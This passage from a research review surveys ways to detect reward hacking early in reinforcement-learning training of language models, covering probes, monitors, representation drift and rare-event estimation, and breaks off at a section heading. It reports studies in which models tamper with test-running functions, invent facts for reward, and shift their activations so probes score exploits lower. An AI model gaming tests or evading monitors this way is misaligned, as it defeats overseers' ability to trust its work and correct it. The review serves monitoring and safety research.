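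The earliest component is hard to interpret because a clear and well-justified judgement of correctness gets a high grade whether or not it is right. At step 40, after this component had crossed its threshold, the model still described 82 per cent of the fixed exploit examples as correct solutions, compared with 14 per cent by step 200. The component's early rise may therefore mean that the model was becoming more explicit about correctness rather than better at judging it. The combined score is less affected by this problem because it also requires a specific explanation of how the solution passes without doing the task.

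The activation probes also rely on hindsight. Beigi and colleagues built the directions from graded answers at step 200, well after onset, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. Someone monitoring a first run would not have had those directions at step 22. The probes' lead of a few steps over the queries also depends on thresholds for two different scales. The 0.35 threshold for the combined score was chosen after the trajectories were known, although the order of events was the same at nearby values.

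A fixed threshold might not transfer to other models either. An instruction-tuned 8B Llama model ended with a higher combined score than the 14B model (0.82 against 0.78) but exploited less (48 per cent against 65 per cent). A 1.5B model stayed low on both measures.

For the copy that trained on the true reward, a score of 0.73 would have wrongly forecast sustained exploitation within 20 steps. The score did reflect the copy's vulnerability, because exploitation came back quickly when the flawed reward returned. It is therefore best read as an estimate of how ready a model is to exploit a reward that allows it. Developers usually do not know whether their reward can be exploited.

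### Failed exploits, retreat and return

Another set of coding experiments shows that exploitation does not always build up steadily. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test added 3. The models could alter the function that ran the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested this.

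Training went through the same three phases in five runs of each model. During roughly the first ten steps, the models tampered with the tests in many outputs but earned little reward, because the altered tests still rejected their solutions. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with limited success. After step 25, they returned to tampering in a form that worked, and this soon became the dominant behavior.

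A monitor that counted only successful exploits would have detected little until the third phase, whereas counting attempts would have triggered an alarm about 25 steps earlier, at the first step. Anyone who saw the attempts die out during the retreat could also have wrongly concluded that training had solved the problem.

To find out why the models returned to the exploit, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. Each step produced 256 outputs, and they tried limits from 50 down to 10. Tighter limits shortened the honest phase and made the successful exploit appear sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to tampering, but the weaker Llama model still did. These results fit the log-odds formula, in which the honest route's reward counts against the exploit.

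Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same pattern in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per condition. On hard problems, of which their 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 20 per cent, exploitation took over in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, of which it initially solved 49 per cent, exploitation took over in 60 per cent of runs, and on average 70 steps later. The honest success rate is not enough to tell whether an exploit exists, but a low rate is a reason to check more often.

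Wu and Tang also looked for internal signs. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about matters other than coding. The sentences in each pair differed mainly in whether they expressed an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the fault. They used 60 pairs to find a "shortcut" direction, which correctly ranked the two sentences in all 20 remaining pairs.

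On coding outputs, the shortcut direction separated exploits from other outputs with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked exploitation less closely and less consistently.

This probe avoids PRIME's hindsight problem because the sentences and the direction exist before training begins. But Wu and Tang scored the policy's current outputs, and they showed only that the average score rose together with the exploit rate, not that it rose first. The result is strong evidence of detection, and they could easily have tested whether the score rises earlier by scoring a fixed set of prompts at every step.

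### Early within an answer

Some probes detect an exploit before the model has finished writing it. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. These networks re-express activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary, and the features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations.

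One study fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. It trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two versions by their features at each token. The monitor averaged the classifier's probabilities over four layers and over the tokens of the answer or its reasoning. It was then tested on versions the classifier had not seen, which were trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 per cent hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95.

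The timing of the signal differed between model families. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen, it grew towards the end, and in Falcon, the pattern depended on the mixture. A rule that stopped generation on an early signal would therefore suit Llama but often miss exploits in Qwen.

Tokens were labeled by which version of the model produced them, so every token from the hacking version counted as hacking, even in an honest sentence. The classifier may therefore also have learned differences in style between the two training sets. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned more than style, though how much style contributed is unclear.

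Meek and colleagues studied longer tasks, in which a 27-billion-parameter model worked on coding problems for up to 120 turns. The highest score along their direction during the last stretch of reasoning predicted better than the average score did whether the model's next action would be an exploit. An alarm based on an average over the whole task could miss a brief peak.

A signal that appears early in an answer is useful for blocking that answer, but it doesn't warn of the switch, because a policy that produces such answers already uses the exploit. Wilhelm and colleagues compared finished models, not successive training steps, and a model trained on 5 per cent hacking examples is not an earlier stage of one trained on 90 per cent.

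Sparse autoencoders can also help to diagnose a finished model. For the reward-tilted distribution, log[p_β(y)/p_0(y)] equals βr(y) minus a constant for the prompt, so comparing a trained policy with its starting policy reveals the reward that would explain the change. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recover this reward from samples of both policies. A sparse autoencoder then splits the reward into features, and the method flags those that contribute unusually much to known exploits. The flagged features detected exploiting outputs with over 90 per cent precision. In principle, the method could be applied to every checkpoint, but it needs examples of the exploit, and samples taken while the exploit is rare would contain too few cases to learn from.

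### Exploits that nobody has labelled

Most of these probes learn from known exploits, but an early warning is most valuable for an unknown one. What they learn transfers to some extent. When Beigi and colleagues held out one type of exploit at a time, their PRIME directions still had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.86. Wu and Tang needed no coding examples. Meek and colleagues extracted directions from coding and used them to adjust the model's activations in ordinary language tasks, which also reduced exploitation there, though they had to reset the thresholds.

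The evidence against transfer comes from exploits that emerged during training. Wong and colleagues rewarded a model for writing biographies with many facts, and it learned to invent facts. Their probe caught 68 per cent of cases in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of those the model later produced. At the same 5 per cent false-flag rate, that drop would cut the lead at 1,000 outputs in the running example from 0.68 to 0.48.

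Moya and colleagues' limit on monitors of pass/fail training applies to activations too, because activations depend only on the input and the weights, and the same training record determines the weights. Probes avoid this limit by using outside knowledge, such as labelled exploits or a concept of cheating that the model learned before reinforcement learning. They should therefore work best on exploits that the model represents as exploits. If a model sincerely treats a wrong answer as right, as the PRIME model did with most exploit examples at step 40, a probe for shortcuts may detect nothing.

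### Drift of representations

Training changes the activations that a probe reads, so a probe can fail even while the concept is still present. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related concepts and then updated the models in several ways. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 per cent of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, and about 14 per cent fell below 0.70. Lowering the models' numerical precision caused far less damage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a faster decline, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

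Other probes have remained stable during training. When Wu and Tang extracted their directions again after reinforcement learning, the new ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes that predict whether an answer will be correct kept AUCs of about 0.72 to 0.77 on much later checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model. Drift depends on the concept and the kind of training, so stability has to be measured in each run.

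A frozen probe can often be repaired easily. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. Feeding the mapped activations to the probe repaired it in all 111 cases that needed it. This restores the probe's ability to tell one text from another, but it could hide a warning. If training makes a model more prone to exploiting on every prompt, the map may remove that general rise as if it were drift. A safer procedure would be to keep a fixed set of labelled examples and record both the mapped and unmapped scores.

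Drift also complicates PRIME's timeline. A direction from step 200 may fit the activations better as training approaches that step, so a score can rise even if the underlying ability does not change. Drift is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the three components rose at different times and the direct queries, which do not use the directions, gave the same order.

### Probes as training targets

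When Wong and colleagues penalised whatever a working probe flagged in a coding environment, most runs still ended in exploitation. The model first learned exploits that the probe already missed. Once exploitation was common, the model's activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. A simulated monitor with random errors did as well or better at similar or lower accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn.

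Discarding flagged outputs instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, though exploits that the probe missed could still spread. Wu and Tang had more success with a penalty based on the shortcut score, which reduced the final exploit rate from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent in one model and from 78.9 to 15.1 per cent in the other. Exploits that survive such a penalty probably score low on the direction, so the direction becomes a less reliable warning sign.

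*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. Training against frozen probes drove the probe's penalty to zero but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Updating the probes after every training step worked much better, and raised one model's honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75. New probes could still detect harmfulness (AUC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUC 0.98 to 0.99) afterwards, about as well as before training. However, every update relied on labelled examples of harmful or dishonest text, and nobody has such examples for an exploit that has yet to appear. In the harmfulness runs, many of the safer responses were disrupted text.

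The simplest precaution when using a probe for early warning is to keep it out of the reward. Some selection pressure remains even then, because a developer who abandons every run that sets off the probe and continues the others will tend to keep runs in which the probe has missed an exploit.

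## Do abrupt transitions give no warning?

A probe can give early warning only if training changes something measurable before exploits spread. One objection from physics is that an abrupt switch may leave little to measure. On this view, the switch from honest work to an exploit is a first-order transition, a jump to a separate state that has become more favourable. The occupied state does not weaken before such a jump, so its recovery from small disturbances does not become slower. Ecologists look for this slowing, called critical slowing down, before a lake or fishery collapses. If early-warning indicators depend on it, developers should expect little warning.

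There is good support for the claim that the old state need not weaken, but much less for the claims that the switch is a first-order transition and that the indicators depend on slowing.

### Why a system can leave a state that has not weakened

Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, picture the state of a system as a ball in a landscape with two valleys. In simplified units, the height of their landscape at position m is

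V(m) = m⁴/4 − m²/2 − hm

where h is an outside push that tilts the landscape. The ball rolls downhill, and small random kicks disturb it. After a kick, it returns to the bottom of its valley at a rate k, the curvature of the valley there. If the kicks have strength σ, the ball's position has a variance of σ²/(2k), and positions a time Δ apart have a correlation of exp(−kΔ). As the valley flattens and k approaches zero, the variance grows without limit and the correlation approaches 1. This is why ecologists look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation.

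The valley flattens in this way at a continuous transition, such as when cooling iron becomes magnetic. A single valley flattens at the bottom and then splits into two. Recovery therefore slows to a halt at the transition, but the state changes gradually.

At a first-order transition, both valleys already exist, and the push makes one deeper than the other. In the formula above, the two are equally deep at h = 0, where each has a curvature of 2. Hagstrom and Levin point out that recovery times and fluctuations stay finite at this point. The curvature of the left valley falls smoothly as h increases through 0, so the motion of a ball resting there doesn't reveal that the other valley has just become deeper.

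The honest outputs in the running example likewise show no sign of the switch.

### Slowing near the spinodal

Hagstrom and Levin also explain why abrupt changes sometimes have precursors. A ball in the shallower valley needs a large kick to get over the ridge, so it may stay there for a very long time. Diamond persists in this way, even though graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary temperatures and pressures. If the push keeps increasing, the ridge eventually disappears, at a point physicists call the spinodal, and the ball rolls away without a kick. The valley flattens as the spinodal approaches, so a system still in its old state should recover from disturbances more and more slowly.

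In the formula, the spinodal lies at h ≈ 0.385. Compared with h = 0, recovery takes about 1.5 times as long halfway to the spinodal, 3.6 times as long at 90 per cent of the way, and 12 times as long at 99 per cent. Most of the slowing therefore comes late, and it is a sign that the old state is about to disappear, which can happen long after the other state became more favourable.

Hagstrom and Levin give an exponent of −1 for the recovery time near the spinodal, which appears to be an error. The curvature, 3m² − 1, reaches zero at m = −1/√3. As the valley bottom nears that point, its distance from it shrinks as the square root of the remaining distance in h, and the curvature shrinks in proportion to that square root. Recovery time is the inverse of curvature, so its exponent is −1/2. They also give −1/2 for susceptibility (how far the valley bottom moves under a small extra push), and in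 their equations susceptibility and recovery time must grow together.

Caddeo, Henriksson and colleagues (2024) also obtain −1/2 in *Spinodal slowing down and scaling in a holographic model*, using a theoretical model of strongly interacting matter in which they suppress random fluctuations. When the system is ten times closer to the spinodal, recovery takes about three times as long if the exponent is −1/2 and ten times as long if it is −1, so the printed value of −1 would make the warning signal look much stronger than it is.

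A laboratory experiment has found slowing at an abrupt transition. In *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition*, Kundu, Bar and colleagues (2023) measured fluctuations in the electrical resistance of vanadium sesquioxide, which switches between conducting and insulating states. It switches near 153 kelvin on cooling and near 162 kelvin on heating, so its state depends on its history (hysteresis). They held the temperature fixed at a series of values and found that the fluctuations became noticeably larger and lasted longer around the transition, on both cooling and heating, but did not diverge.

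Kundu and colleagues attribute the slowing to the spinodal and explain why such slowing is rarely visible. Where particles interact only with near neighbours, a small region can change state by chance and spread long before the system reaches the spinodal, so the spinodal has no physical meaning. In vanadium sesquioxide, strain in the crystal links distant regions and probably prevents this. Their measurements refute the claim that abrupt transitions never have precursors, but they do not show that a language model in training has a spinodal or, if it does, that the model would stay in its old state long enough to approach it.

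### Transitions that start by chance

Some systems leave a stable state because of an unusual run of random events. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) studied such cases in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* by simulating populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They held all conditions constant, so no population was becoming less stable, but 266 collapsed by chance. In those 266, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapse, much more than in the simulations as a whole.

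These apparent warnings are false. A population that reaches the threshold by chance must do so through a rapid series of losses, and successive losses look like autocorrelation. During those losses, the population is still more likely to recover than to collapse. Choosing cases because they ended in collapse makes this pattern more common in the sample. Boettiger and Hastings compare this selection error to the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats evidence that would be rare for an innocent person as proof of guilt.

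Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, showed that the same pattern precedes any large random excursion, even in a system with only one stable state, which has no other state to collapse into. They also cite a result that, if typical fluctuations have size σ, the wait for an excursion of size L grows roughly as exp(L²/σ²), while the time the excursion itself takes grows only as log(L/σ). Increasing L from 3σ to 4σ makes the wait about 1,100 times longer but the excursion only about a quarter longer, so rare jumps are hard to foresee and happen quickly once they begin.

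Training can also depend on chance. At a starting share of one in a million, a batch of 256 outputs contains an exploit about once in 3,900 steps. If one lucky find starts the spread, no measurement of the policy's stability could have predicted the step at which it happened. (A measurement of the exploit's probability could still have shown that such a find was likely.)

The selection problem applies to reward hacking. A researcher who searches only the runs that ended in exploitation for rising autocorrelation will probably find some. Analyzing repeated runs, including those without exploitation, avoids the problem. Deng and colleagues used ten independently seeded runs for each of the eight coding recipes in their main test. They also found that a model that exploited more before training could take substantially longer to reach onset, so the initial exploit rate does not determine when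 the switch happens.

Slowing can also be absent for reasons other than chance. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, describe systems that tip because conditions change faster than the system can follow, even though the state it was following remains stable. They warn that variance and autocorrelation may then fail as warning signs, as they may with short records or correlated noise. A sudden change in the KL penalty or the mix of prompts might tip a training run in the same way.

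*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013), a review, describes a case that resembles an exploit spreading between prompts. In some models of dry grassland, each patch can be green or bare and influences its neighbours. Once rainfall passes a value called the Maxwell point, one changed patch can convert the whole landscape, even though an isolated patch would still be far from losing stability. The landscape therefore shows no slowing beforehand. The review also covers smooth changes that do produce slowing, so slowing is neither necessary for an abrupt change nor sufficient to predict one.

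### The two-route case has no second valley

Hagstrom and Levin note that equilibrium quantities in finite systems change smoothly with outside conditions, and that true jumps appear only in the limit of infinite size. The tilted distribution also changes smoothly for outputs of any finite length. This only partly answers the objection, because a smooth change over 0.09 units of β leaves almost as little time to react as a jump. Whether the policy can get stuck in its old state matters more.

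Treat each route as a single option, let G be the reward gap between them, and write z for the exploit's log-odds and z_0 for their starting value. Up to a constant, the KL-penalised objective is

J(w) = wG − (1/β) × [w log(w/ε) + (1−w) log((1−w)/(1−ε))]

Its slope with respect to the exploit share w is

dJ/dw = G − (z − z_0)/β

Because z rises with w, this slope falls steadily and crosses zero exactly once, at z* = z_0 + βG. The objective therefore has a single peak, and the policy has one resting point at each β. If training had time to settle at each value, raising β and then lowering it again would return the policy to the same share, without hysteresis. With G = 5, the resting point is z* = −13.8 + 5β, as in the running example.

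How fast the policy returns to its resting point depends on the training method. Under plain policy gradient, which moves the parameter z in proportion to the slope of the objective, a change in z alters w at the rate w(1−w). With a learning rate η, this gives

dz/dt = (η/β) × w(1−w) × (z* − z)

so small disturbances near the resting point die away at the rate ηw(1−w)/β.

| Optimisation strength β | Exploit share w | Recovery speed compared with the switch |
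|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 0.2% |
| 1.60 | 0.30% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 21% | 74% |
| 2.76 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 77% | 66% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 8% |

The exploit would first appear in a sample of 1,000 outputs at β = 1.60. Between that point and the switch, recovery gets about 49 times faster, so autocorrelation would fall before the switch and rise after it, the opposite of the ecologists' pattern. The exploit share would still fluctuate more as the switch approached, even without slower recovery, because the same small change in log-odds moves a share of 50 per cent about 25 times as far as a share of 1 per cent.

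These results depend on the training method. Natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, removes the factor w(1−w) and leaves a recovery rate of η/β. With this method, recovery slows by about 40 per cent between β = 1.60 and the switch, but it keeps slowing at the same gradual pace afterwards and would do so even if neither option were an exploit.

### A plateau without a second valley

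Training can still look abrupt even though the objective has only one peak. Suppose β is so large from the start that the penalty hardly matters. Under plain policy gradient, the exploit share w then grows at the rate ηG × w²(1−w)². If it starts at one in a million, it stays below 0.3 per cent for more than 99.9 per cent of the time before the switch. The average reward would therefore stay nearly flat for a long time and then change suddenly.

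The change would still give a fairly long warning relative to its duration. The exploit's share takes 344/(ηG) units of time to climb from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 27/(ηG) to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The time between first seeing the exploit in 1,000 outputs and the switch is therefore about 13 times as long as the climb from 10 to 90 per cent. In the tilted distribution, this ratio is only 1.3. The calculation uses the average gradient, so it leaves out the role of luck in finding the exploit at all.

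History also matters more when several options earn high rewards. In the simulations in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the high-reward action that was more likely at the start eventually dominated. A real network has shared parameters, so its training could have resting points that the two-route calculation lacks. In the PRIME experiment, exploitation returned quickly once the flawed reward was restored, which suggests that training there depended on its history.

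Critical slowing down could appear in training if the exploit at first earned less reward than honest attempts and gradually came to earn more. Suppose training changes the exploit's log-odds at a rate proportional to its reward advantage D, which starts negative. A chance increase in exploits then dies away at a rate proportional to the size of D, so it lasts longer as D approaches zero. Once D is positive, the increase grows instead. D could rise in this way if a curriculum made honest success steadily harder, or if the model slowly became better at carrying out the exploit.

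Ecologists have seen slowing before a transition of this kind. Boettiger and colleagues describe an experiment on water fleas in which reducing the food supply pushed the population's growth rate below zero, and several indicators of slowing rose before the population died out. The review classes such transitions as gradual, because the population shrinks smoothly towards zero. The corresponding exploit would grow smoothly from zero, so slowing would be most likely to give warning of a gradual switch. In the running example, the exploit has the higher reward from the start, so D never changes sign.

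### How abrupt onsets are in real training

In their study of flawed AI judges, Wang and colleagues found that exploitation emerged gradually in Qwen3-4B, a language model trained with GRPO. They define its onset by thresholds on two measurements, the gap between the flawed and the clean score and how often high-scoring outputs contain the rewarded feature. Because the change was gradual, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the range of onsets. In five of the six runs with exploitation, the range was between 4 and 46 steps wide. In the sixth, which rewarded a particular output format, it was 142 steps wide, from step 301 to step 443.

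Although emergence was gradual, use of the feature increased by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps of onset in every run except the one that rewarded format. Wang and colleagues suggest that format was slower because the model had difficulty producing it. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66 per cent of the time and each of the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

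They also varied the bonus for the flawed feature between 0.3 and 1.0. At every bonus size, the format feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring outputs. In the tilted distribution, the largest bonus would have made this growth more than three times as fast as the smallest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards may explain part of the difference, but the result is further evidence that β does not convert directly into training steps.

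One early measurement did track the order in which exploitation began. Over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had taken hold, Wang and colleagues compared how often each rewarded feature appeared in good and poor answers. On the instruction-following data, the odds of the three exploited features appearing in good answers were 0.53, 0.86 and 1.09 times their odds in poor answers. Exploitation began earlier when this ratio was higher, at steps 478, 301 and 116 respectively. On the health data, the ratios were 0.57, 0.91 and 1.02, and exploitation began at steps 460, 91 and 68. A feature that accompanies good answers probably spreads early because training rewards the two together.

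Six runs are too few to establish a forecasting rule, and only someone who already knows which feature to look for can compute the ratio. Even so, the ratio, which is unrelated to slowing, correctly ordered the onsets within each dataset. Two further settings produced no exploitation during training. Wang and colleagues left them out of the comparison of onsets and suspect that the rewarded features were too rare for the model to discover in time.

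Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues reported longer plateaus and faster changes in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They trained small neural networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid, where the cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. A typical network first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. It kept each intermediate strategy for a long time, then switched quickly to the next.

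Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a theory of Bayesian learning, in which evidence shifts probability between regions of parameter space. Compare a simple strategy with a more complex one that loses less reward. After n observed episodes, the log-odds of the complex strategy are approximately

n × (its advantage in average reward) − log n × (its extra complexity)

The first term grows faster than the second, so the complex strategy eventually takes over. As in the switch between routes, the new strategy starts with a handicap and overcomes it as its advantage accumulates, and the old one need not become unstable. In this theory, the transition is between competing states. But Elliott and colleagues leave open how the Bayesian account relates to gradient training, so the experiments confirm its qualitative predictions without showing that real networks switch for the reason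 proposed.

The timing of the changes varied across the 14 or 15 random seeds used for each of 12 settings, and in some settings the networks skipped the middle strategy. The local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, averaged about 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages of one setting. It rose rapidly during each change, so it identifies a new stage but gives no clear advance warning of one. Because the grid has only 14,520 possible states, a follow-up could calculate a network's exact behaviour at every checkpoint and test whether the next strategy was already becoming more likely during a plateau.

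These networks show that reinforcement learning can change behaviour abruptly, but they were learning the intended task, not hacking the reward. The onsets in Wang and colleagues' runs are more relevant to exploits, and they were fast but not instantaneous.

### Which indicators need slowing

The absence of slowing in the old state does not rule out a warning, because most of the proposed indicators measure something other than that state's recovery.

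| Indicator | Needs slower recovery | Needs exploits among the policy's current outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation of the exploit rate | Yes | Yes |
| Variance of reward between routes | No | Yes |
| Two peaks in the reward distribution | No | Yes |
| Reward-model disagreement on current outputs | No | Yes |
| Reward-model disagreement on outputs from a separate search | No | No |
| Probe scores on current outputs | No | Yes |
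| Probe scores or direct queries on fixed inputs | No | No |

The variance in the table is the spread of scores within one checkpoint. Mixing two routes increases this spread even if the policy is steady. Critical slowing down affects a different variance, that of the policy's state over time.

Direct queries on fixed inputs avoid both requirements, as does a search for outputs on which the reward models disagree. For example, the 40-step lead of PRIME's combined query score does not depend on slower recovery.

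The objection therefore applies to fewer indicators than it seems to. Before a first-order transition, the occupied state may show no sign of the change, but the relative weight of the competing state increases. Estimating the weight of the exploit will reveal this increase, which a monitor that looks only at typical honest outputs will miss.

### Warnings from autocorrelation

Chauhan makes the strongest claim for critical slowing down in language-model training, reporting alarms 700 to 2,800 steps before onset. Chauhan computes the hacking rate separately for each of five levels of problem difficulty, removes the trend, and raises an alarm when the correlation between successive values in a sliding window exceeds 0.7.

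Chauhan lists onsets for four kinds of reward at five levels of difficulty, and only eight of these 20 combinations had an onset within 10,000 steps. The recall figures imply that the alarm caught six of the eight. With final-answer rewards, it caught one of three onsets. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

The absence of false alarms is also only limited evidence that the false alarm rate is low. If each of the 12 combinations without an onset counts as one independent run, a rate as high as 22 per cent would still be compatible with seeing none. Chauhan does include these combinations, though, and so avoids the error of studying only cases that ended in a transition.

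Chauhan describes the 50-step comparison of reward variance as real training, but does not say whether the onsets and alarms came from training runs or from a simulation. Until that is clear, the onsets and alarms cannot count as evidence that language models slow down before they start to exploit a reward.

An autocorrelation alarm also works poorly when exploits are rare, whatever the source of the data. If no exploits appear in the sample, the measured rate is zero at every step and its autocorrelation is undefined. If a few appear, most of the variation comes from sampling noise, which is independent from step to step and pulls the autocorrelation towards zero. The autocorrelation can exceed 0.7 only if real fluctuations in the rate have at least 2.3 times the variance of the sampling noise. With 100 outputs per measurement and an average exploit rate of 1 per cent, the true rate would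 need a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so exploits would have to arrive in noticeable bursts.

Smoothing the rate before computing the correlation would overcome this limit only by creating artificial autocorrelation, because neighbouring averages share data. Removing the trend imperfectly has a similar effect when exploitation is already growing. Either could produce an alarm before the rate reaches a high onset threshold, even if the system has not become less stable.

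A fair test would compare the alarm with simpler rules. In a separate set of 24 runs, Chauhan found that true accuracy began to fall after roughly 1,500 to 1,667 steps under all eight kinds of supervision. Stopping every run at step 1,000 would have given about 500 steps of warning in those runs without measuring anything. The labelled records of Deng and colleagues could be used to compare the alarm with both the step number and a plain count of exploits. They could also help distinguish two explanations of the switch, because autocorrelation should rise before onset if an old state is losing stability, but should fall, once sampling noise is removed, if the two-route calculation is roughly right for the training method.

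## Estimating the exploit while it is still rare

Instead of waiting for the honest route to weaken, a developer could measure how common the exploit is and project its growth.

### Projecting the switch from two measurements

Suppose a developer measures an exploit share of 0.1 per cent at β ≈ 1.38 and 1 per cent at β ≈ 1.84. The log-odds are then −6.91 and −4.60, so they have risen by 2.31 over 0.46 units of β, a slope of 5. At that slope they need another 0.92 to reach zero, which puts the switch at β ≈ 2.76. In general, if z_1 and z_2 are the log-odds at β_1 and β_2,

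projected switch = β_2 − z_2 × (β_2 − β_1)/(z_2 − z_1)

The projection estimates how much time is left before the switch, so a developer can judge whether the run will end first. It does not give an earlier warning, since a sample of 1,000 outputs would probably reveal the exploit by β ≈ 1.60.

An accurate projection requires many outputs. When a sample contains k exploits, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√k. A sample of 1,000 outputs at the first point contains one exploit on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains two, the projected switch moves from 2.76 to 3.16. With 10,000 outputs at each point, the standard error of the projected switch falls to 0.14.

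Under the tilt, one measurement can be enough to project the switch, because the slope of the log-odds equals the gap between the two routes' average rewards. A sample of 1,000 outputs at β ≈ 1.84 contains about ten exploits. Comparing their scores with the honest scores gives the gap, and the projected switch point has a standard error of 0.09. A second measurement is still a useful check because it shows how fast the exploit actually grew.

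Detection errors can distort the estimate more than sampling error does. Suppose a detector catches every exploit but also flags 1 per cent of honest outputs. The measured shares are then 1.1 and 2.0 per cent, and the projected switch moves to β ≈ 4.83. Subtracting the false flags would correct this if their rate is known and constant.

The line also bends if the reward gap changes. When exploit scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the same two shares project a switch at β = 2.23, close to the true value of 2.17. When every exploit scores exactly 5, the projected switch at β ≈ 4.0 never happens, because the gap shrinks as honest work improves.

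### From optimisation strength to training steps

Developers watch training steps rather than β, and the exploit's log-odds need not be linear in steps. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses a simple model in which training can change only the proportions of a few fixed behaviours. In this model, the exploit's log-odds rise linearly under natural gradient ascent, while under ordinary gradient ascent 1/w changes nearly linearly when the exploit is rare.

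Suppose the exploit share took 100 steps to grow from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The switch is 199 steps away if the share's log-odds grow linearly, but only 12 steps away under ordinary gradient ascent. A developer who wrongly assumed linear growth in log-odds could therefore expect about 16 times as much warning as they would get.

Data in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) allow a rough comparison. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using a particular word, which was different in each run. The last two columns below show the times that the two growth rules predict when fitted to the word with a starting share of 7.81 per cent.

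| Starting share of stories with the word | Steps to reach one half | Straight line in log-odds | Ordinary gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 150 |
| 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 220 |
| 0.16% | just over 100 | 29 | 430 |

The straight line works for the two more common words, but the rarer ones took much longer than it predicts, though far less time than ordinary gradient ascent takes. The evidence is thin because the three lowest shares correspond to counts of one, two and three in 640 stories, and some words fit this account better than others.

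Prime Intellect also kept the hidden bonus fixed and varied the difficulty of the visible task. The hidden word reached half of outputs in 38 steps when the visible task was too hard for the model, in 47 to 51 when the model had already mastered it, and in 58 to 77 when the model could still improve. In the tilted distribution, a bonus unrelated to the rest of the score would have spread equally fast in all these cases. If a projection is made while honest work is improving and that progress soon stalls, the exploit may therefore spread sooner than projected.

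### Measuring exploits that ordinary samples miss

Direct counts only work once exploits appear in the sample. Importance sampling can measure rarer events by drawing outputs from a second model, the proposal, which produces the event more often, and then correcting for the difference. If p is the policy and q the proposal, the exploit share is

w = average, over outputs y drawn from q, of [1 if y is an exploit, otherwise 0] × p(y)/q(y)

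The formula is exact if q can produce every exploit that p can. In the running example, suppose half of the proposal's outputs are exploits, in the same relative proportions as the policy's own. At the start, each exploit gets a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 100 outputs are enough to estimate the log-odds to within about 0.1. Measurements at β = 0 and β = 0.5 would then estimate the β at which the switch happens with a standard error of 0.14, 2.26 units of β in advance.

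Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, came close to this ideal for a different rare event, harmful answers to a fixed request. Their proposal distribution was the model with a direction associated with harmful answers added to its activations. They kept it close to the original model by mixing in the original's predictions or by switching back to the original after the first part of the answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and their estimates matched direct counts that used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

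*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs no proposal. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. This requires a way to recognise progress towards an exploit before the output is complete. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) covers the related problem of how often a model will misbehave over many more queries, but not changes from further training.

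The main danger is a proposal that misses the policy's most common kind of exploit. If that kind makes up 99 per cent of exploits, nearly every estimate will be about 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error.

### EleutherAI's test on reward hacking

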